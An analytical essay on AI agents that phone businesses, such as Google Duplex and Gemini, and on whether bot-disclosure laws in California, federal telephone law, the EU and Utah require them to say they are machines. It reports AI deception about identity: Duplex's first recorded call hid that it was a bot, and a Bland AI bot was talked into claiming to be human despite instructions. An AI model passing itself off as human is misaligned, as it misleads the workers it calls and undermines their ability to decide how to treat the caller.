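Calls take up employees' time even when the bot identifies itself. In 2018 Gruber could argue that the restaurant would have received a call anyway and that nobody lost anything by it. That argument is much less convincing when one person can have several groomers phoned after a minute of typing, since at most one of them is likely to get the job. Woodward's errand took up time at two dealerships and produced one booking. Thubron expected that plenty of businesses would dislike the calls "announcement or not",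 especially if they received many enquiries that led to nothing.

Liam Lytton, who runs a search-marketing agency in Vancouver, told Retail Insider that the software "is not charmed by a friendly receptionist" and just records the quote and how fast it came. An employee who needs to check with the owner may therefore lose the customer to a competitor who named a price at once. The business usually doesn't see the summary the customer gets and cannot correct it. Lytton sells advice on getting found by such systems, so he benefits when businesses take them seriously.

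Rushed answers can cause trouble on listing calls too. Marqii, a company that markets to restaurants, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who guesses under pressure that the restaurant closes at eight on Halloween, when the listing correctly says seven. Google changes the listing, and customers arrive to find the doors locked. Google says it reviews changes resulting from these calls, and the review can take up to five business days. But a reviewer may not be able to tell that the employee guessed wrong.

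Google says it limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that Google had switched the calls on by default, and marketers who managed local listings were annoyed that owners had to opt out. Opting out now puts a shop at a disadvantage, because customers use the calls to compare prices and the shop gives no quote while its competitors do.

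## What bot-disclosure laws require of such a call

Google had no clear legal duty to make its promise in 2018. Legislators have since passed several bot-disclosure laws, which require automated systems to reveal in specified circumstances that they are not human, but they wrote most of these laws with other bots in mind. If an AI phones a salon, books a haircut for a client and never says it is a machine, as Duplex did in the first recording, California's bot law almost certainly allows the call. Federal telephone law may forbid it if the salon answers on a mobile phone, but not because the caller failed to say it was a machine. The European Union's AI Act requires the caller to be identified as an AI.

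### California's SB 1001

Senator Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 on 5 February 2018, three months before the Duplex demonstration, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1001* (2018). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) summarized an early version on 24 April. That version covered anyone who used a bot to interact with people in California online, on any subject, "with the intention of misleading" them and without clearly disclosing that the bot was not a natural person. The governor signed a much narrower version on 28 September.

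The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), took effect on 1 July 2019. It still requires an "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but the bot's user must now also be trying to deceive that person about the content of the message, and doing so either to give them an incentive to buy or sell something or to influence a vote.

The salon call does not meet the law's requirement of deception about content. The client exists, wants a haircut and intends to pay for it, so the employee is not deceived about the booking. The voice may have led her to believe a person was calling, but the law does not punish that deception by itself.

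The definitions are a second obstacle. A "bot" is "an automated online account" whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". An account is "online" if it appears on a public website, a web application or a "digital application". The client may have typed the request into an app, but the employee only hears a voice on the telephone. A lawyer could argue that the call comes from a digital application, but it is a stretch to say that the call appears on one. Because "person" includes corporations, a company could also claim that its bot's actions are the result of a person, namely the company. A court would be unlikely to accept this, since it would exempt almost every commercial bot.

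The commercial purpose is the easiest condition to satisfy. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers have generally read it to include any customer-service bot. Booking a haircut leads to a sale, but a customer who asks to buy something is not obviously giving the salon an incentive to sell it. Even on the broad reading, the call does not meet the law's other conditions.

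If the law did apply, a short disclosure would be a complete defence, provided it was "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the other person that the caller was a bot. Duplex's line in the June 2018 tests, "I'm Google's automated booking service", would very likely have met that standard, though Huffman's vaguer suggestion, "I'm the Google assistant", might not have.

### Duplex in the debate over the law

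Duplex did not prompt SB 1001, which was already before the legislature when Google demonstrated Duplex and became narrower afterward. In an opinion piece for BuzzFeed News that discussed both, the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Madeline Lamo wrote that the bill's legislative history showed concern about Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. That concern explains why the law covers online accounts and votes, and why it applies so poorly to a phone booking.

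The legislature narrowed the bill after objections about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the bill unless it was amended, citing a draft paper by Lamo and Calo in support. It objected that a rule meant to stop political and consumer manipulation would also apply to artists. The later versions covered only commerce and elections, which partly addressed that objection. The timing suggests that such objections affected the text, but does not prove it.

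Lamo and Calo begin *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) with Duplex, observing that a receptionist is unlikely to know that the caller is a machine unless Google says so. They define bots broadly enough to include those that phone people, and warn that disclosure laws could reach assistants such as Duplex. But they add in a footnote that no proposed legislation had yet addressed AI assistants.

### The attempt to widen it

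In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to turn SB 1001 into something close to a general duty to disclose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) sets out the amended text, which dropped the requirements of deceptive intent and a commercial or electoral purpose. It covered any autonomous bot that "a reasonable person communicating with the bot could believe is a human being". It required anyone using such a bot to make sure it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, answered truthfully if asked about its identity, and did not try to mislead people about it.

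The salon call would have broken the first of these rules if a court accepted that a phone caller was an "automated online account or application". The committee was clearly worried about phone calls. It warned that lifelike voices could trick people into thinking they were talking to a person, and described how Bland AI's customer-service bot, in a mock call from a dermatology office, could be talked into claiming to be human despite instructions to disclose.

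The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). SB 1001 seems to have survived unchanged. The summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), a law on customer-service chatbots passed that September, still describes a ban on misleading people about a bot's identity to encourage a sale. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and concerns people who contact a company, whereas Duplex contacts companies on a person's behalf.

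### Telephone law

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed that these words "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". Such calls therefore "require the prior express consent of the called party" unless an exemption applies (FCC, 2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reports that the restrictions still apply when a live agent controls an artificial voice to appear to be the one speaking.

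How the act applies to the salon depends on whether its phone is a landline or a mobile. The act does not restrict prerecorded calls to landlines unless they are advertisements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). A request for a haircut is not an advertisement, so an AI can call the salon's landline without permission. Mobile phones, including those used by businesses, have much stronger protection, so a stylist who takes bookings on a mobile might be able to object. Advertising the number invites customers to call, but it does not obviously amount to consent to an artificial voice.

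Besides the duty to get consent, an artificial-voice caller must already say at the start who is responsible for the call. But the FCC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that its rules "do not require pre-call disclosures about the technology used". An AI that began "I'm calling from Google" could identify the company correctly and still leave the salon employee thinking she was talking to one of its staff.

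In August 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that would have filled this gap by requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose this clearly "at the beginning of each call". The proposed definition covered any outgoing call in which software generated the voice, whether or not anyone meant to deceive or sell. The salon call would have broken the rule as soon as the AI moved on to the booking without making this disclosure.

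The agency also asked whether a special tone could serve as the disclosure, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls from a company while still accepting its other automated calls. It proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. Announcing that such a call is AI-generated could be misleading, since a person is choosing the words.

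The comment period ended in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a pending House bill that would require disclosure in robocalls where AI imitates a human. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the FCC was weighing a request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices.

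The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2905* (2024) requires certain automated callers to "inform the person called if the prerecorded message uses an artificial voice". But it applies only to automatic dialing-announcing devices, which dial numbers and play a recording. Duplex and Gemini compose their replies during the conversation, so this law does not cover the salon call either.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged this limit in *AB 2905 (Low)* (2024), calling the bill's scope "quite narrow" and noting that it did not address scammers who talk to their victims in real time. The rule would also suit Duplex poorly, because it requires a live person to introduce the call in a natural voice and ask for consent before the machine begins, and that person could just as easily book the appointment.

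The recording notices that some states require do not fill the gap either.

### The EU and Utah

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to what Google's critics wanted in 2018. A provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not depend on an intent to deceive, a sale or the use of a website. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

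The main exception applies when the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. A flat, robotic voice reading out a menu might qualify, but a voice that says "Mm-hmm" while the employee looks for a free appointment would not. The exception becomes harder to justify as the voice sounds more human. The article therefore requires disclosure on a call to a salon in Paris, and the company that provides the system is responsible for it, whatever the customer would have preferred.

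The timing of the disclosure could also matter. In one of the 2018 press tests, Duplex asked for a reservation and identified itself only in its second turn. A regulator might accept that as part of the first interaction, but disclosing in the opening sentence would be safer.

Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act would have given some providers longer to mark AI-generated content, but it did not change the date for this duty. Gemini's booking calls are available only in the United States, so the duty would start to affect them if Google brought them to Europe.

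Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, amended in 2025, imposes a much lighter duty. In ordinary consumer transactions, a supplier that uses generative AI must disclose it when someone clearly asks whether they are dealing with a machine. The salon employee had no reason to ask, so such a rule would not have helped her. Even if she had asked, the rule probably would not have applied, because the salon was the supplier and the AI was calling for the consumer.

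Legislators usually picture a company's bot talking to a customer, so American consumer law commonly protects the customer. Duplex instead called workers on a customer's behalf, and those workers have fewer rights even though they are just as easy to fool.

### Arguments over a general duty

The simplest argument for a general duty to disclose is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a bot. Wilson argued for her bill by saying that Californians "deserve to know" this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a strong case that the state had an important interest in people knowing this wherever someone might reasonably mistake a bot for a human. It added that people who trust a human-sounding voice may give away private information.

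A salon employee reveals little more than the opening hours and the free appointments, so in her case the argument has to rest on the deception itself. That is enough for people who think a harmless deception is still wrong. People who want to see an injury first, as Gruber did, will find the argument weak for a single haircut booking but stronger for all the calls together, since workers who cannot tell which callers are machines cannot decide how to treat them.

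In the United States, the main argument against a general duty to disclose rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lamo and Calo accept that requiring a bot to label itself is far from censorship, but they conclude that a single rule for all bots would cover too much, because the state needs a reason that fits each kind of bot. Preventing election fraud, for example, would not justify requiring disclosure from an artist who wants the audience to wonder whether a person is behind an account.

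Lamo and Calo's free-speech argument is much less of a threat to a rule about business calls. American courts are relatively tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, and Lamo and Calo themselves say that requiring commercial bots to disclose automation seems reasonable. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment, even recommends expanding the commercial part of SB 1001 to reduce the risk of a successful free-speech challenge. Courts developed this tolerant approach for sellers addressing consumers, however, and the caller here represents a buyer. But the company that supplies the voice is still selling a service, and "this is an automated call" is a purely factual statement.

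Lamo and Calo also worry that enforcement could end people's anonymity, because someone accused of running an undisclosed bot might have to reveal their identity to prove that they are human. This problem seems manageable for Duplex calls. If a restaurant mistakes a call-centre worker for software, Google can use its own records to show that a person made the call, so the worker should not have to give a name. A small company without such records would find this harder.

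The EFF repeated the constitutional objection to Wilson's bill in 2025, arguing that requiring every chatbot to disclose itself, even harmless ones, served no significant interest. The committee, which had raised serious First Amendment concerns about SB 1001 in 2018, replied that the technology had changed since then. Restricting a traditional program restricts the speech of the person who wrote its sentences, but nobody chooses a generative model's sentences in advance, so the committee thought the model's link to anyone's protected expression was weaker. It drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may "attenuate the connection" between an AI's actions and people's rights of expression.

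By this reasoning, a Gemini call has less protection than a fixed script would. However, the committee conceded that a bot might follow a person's message so closely that the person's own rights applied. A booking call arguably does this, since the user has chosen the salon, the service and the time. But a disclosure adds only one true sentence to the call and leaves the user's request unchanged.

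The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* makes the more practical criticism that imprecise labelling laws can suppress legitimate speech without solving the problems that inspired them. This is a good objection to using labels against disinformation, where the worst offenders will ignore the law and labelling one account honestly does nothing about thousands of false ones. It has less force against a rule for booking calls, because the problem in the salon was that an employee did not know she was talking to a machine, and telling her solves it.

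### What disclosure costs

A disclosure is easy to program. The committee pointed out that a bot can give it before the other person speaks, so it does not depend on how the conversation goes. It is harder to make sure that the bot never denies being a machine later in the call, and this needs testing. The larger drawback is that people may treat the caller differently once they know it is a bot.

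Luo, Tong and colleagues measured how disclosure affects sales in *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment published in 2019. A financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers did and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Disclosing later in the call reduced the drop in purchases, but by then the deception has already had most of its effect.

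Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar effect outside sales. Their 2019 paper, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, cites Duplex as an example of the technology that had led people to demand transparency. Almost 700 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told some of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots that passed for human were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate. They lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots, and playing with a cooperative bot did not remove participants' prejudice against bots.

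These results make Huffman's claim about hang-ups more believable, but they probably overstate the effect of disclosure on a call to book a haircut. Luo's customers were asked to spend money, whereas a salon earns money from a booking. The players in the second experiment had to trust their partner over many rounds, but a salon employee only has to write a name in a diary. Google has still not published a comparison of booking calls with and without the disclosure, which would measure the effect directly.

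The experiments are also relevant to whether disclosure should be left to companies. If an honest opening loses calls, a company that promises one is at a disadvantage against a competitor that says nothing, and has a reason to make the wording vaguer over time. A legal duty would put both companies in the same position. It would also give the salon employee a rule that, unlike Google's promise, the company cannot change by itself.
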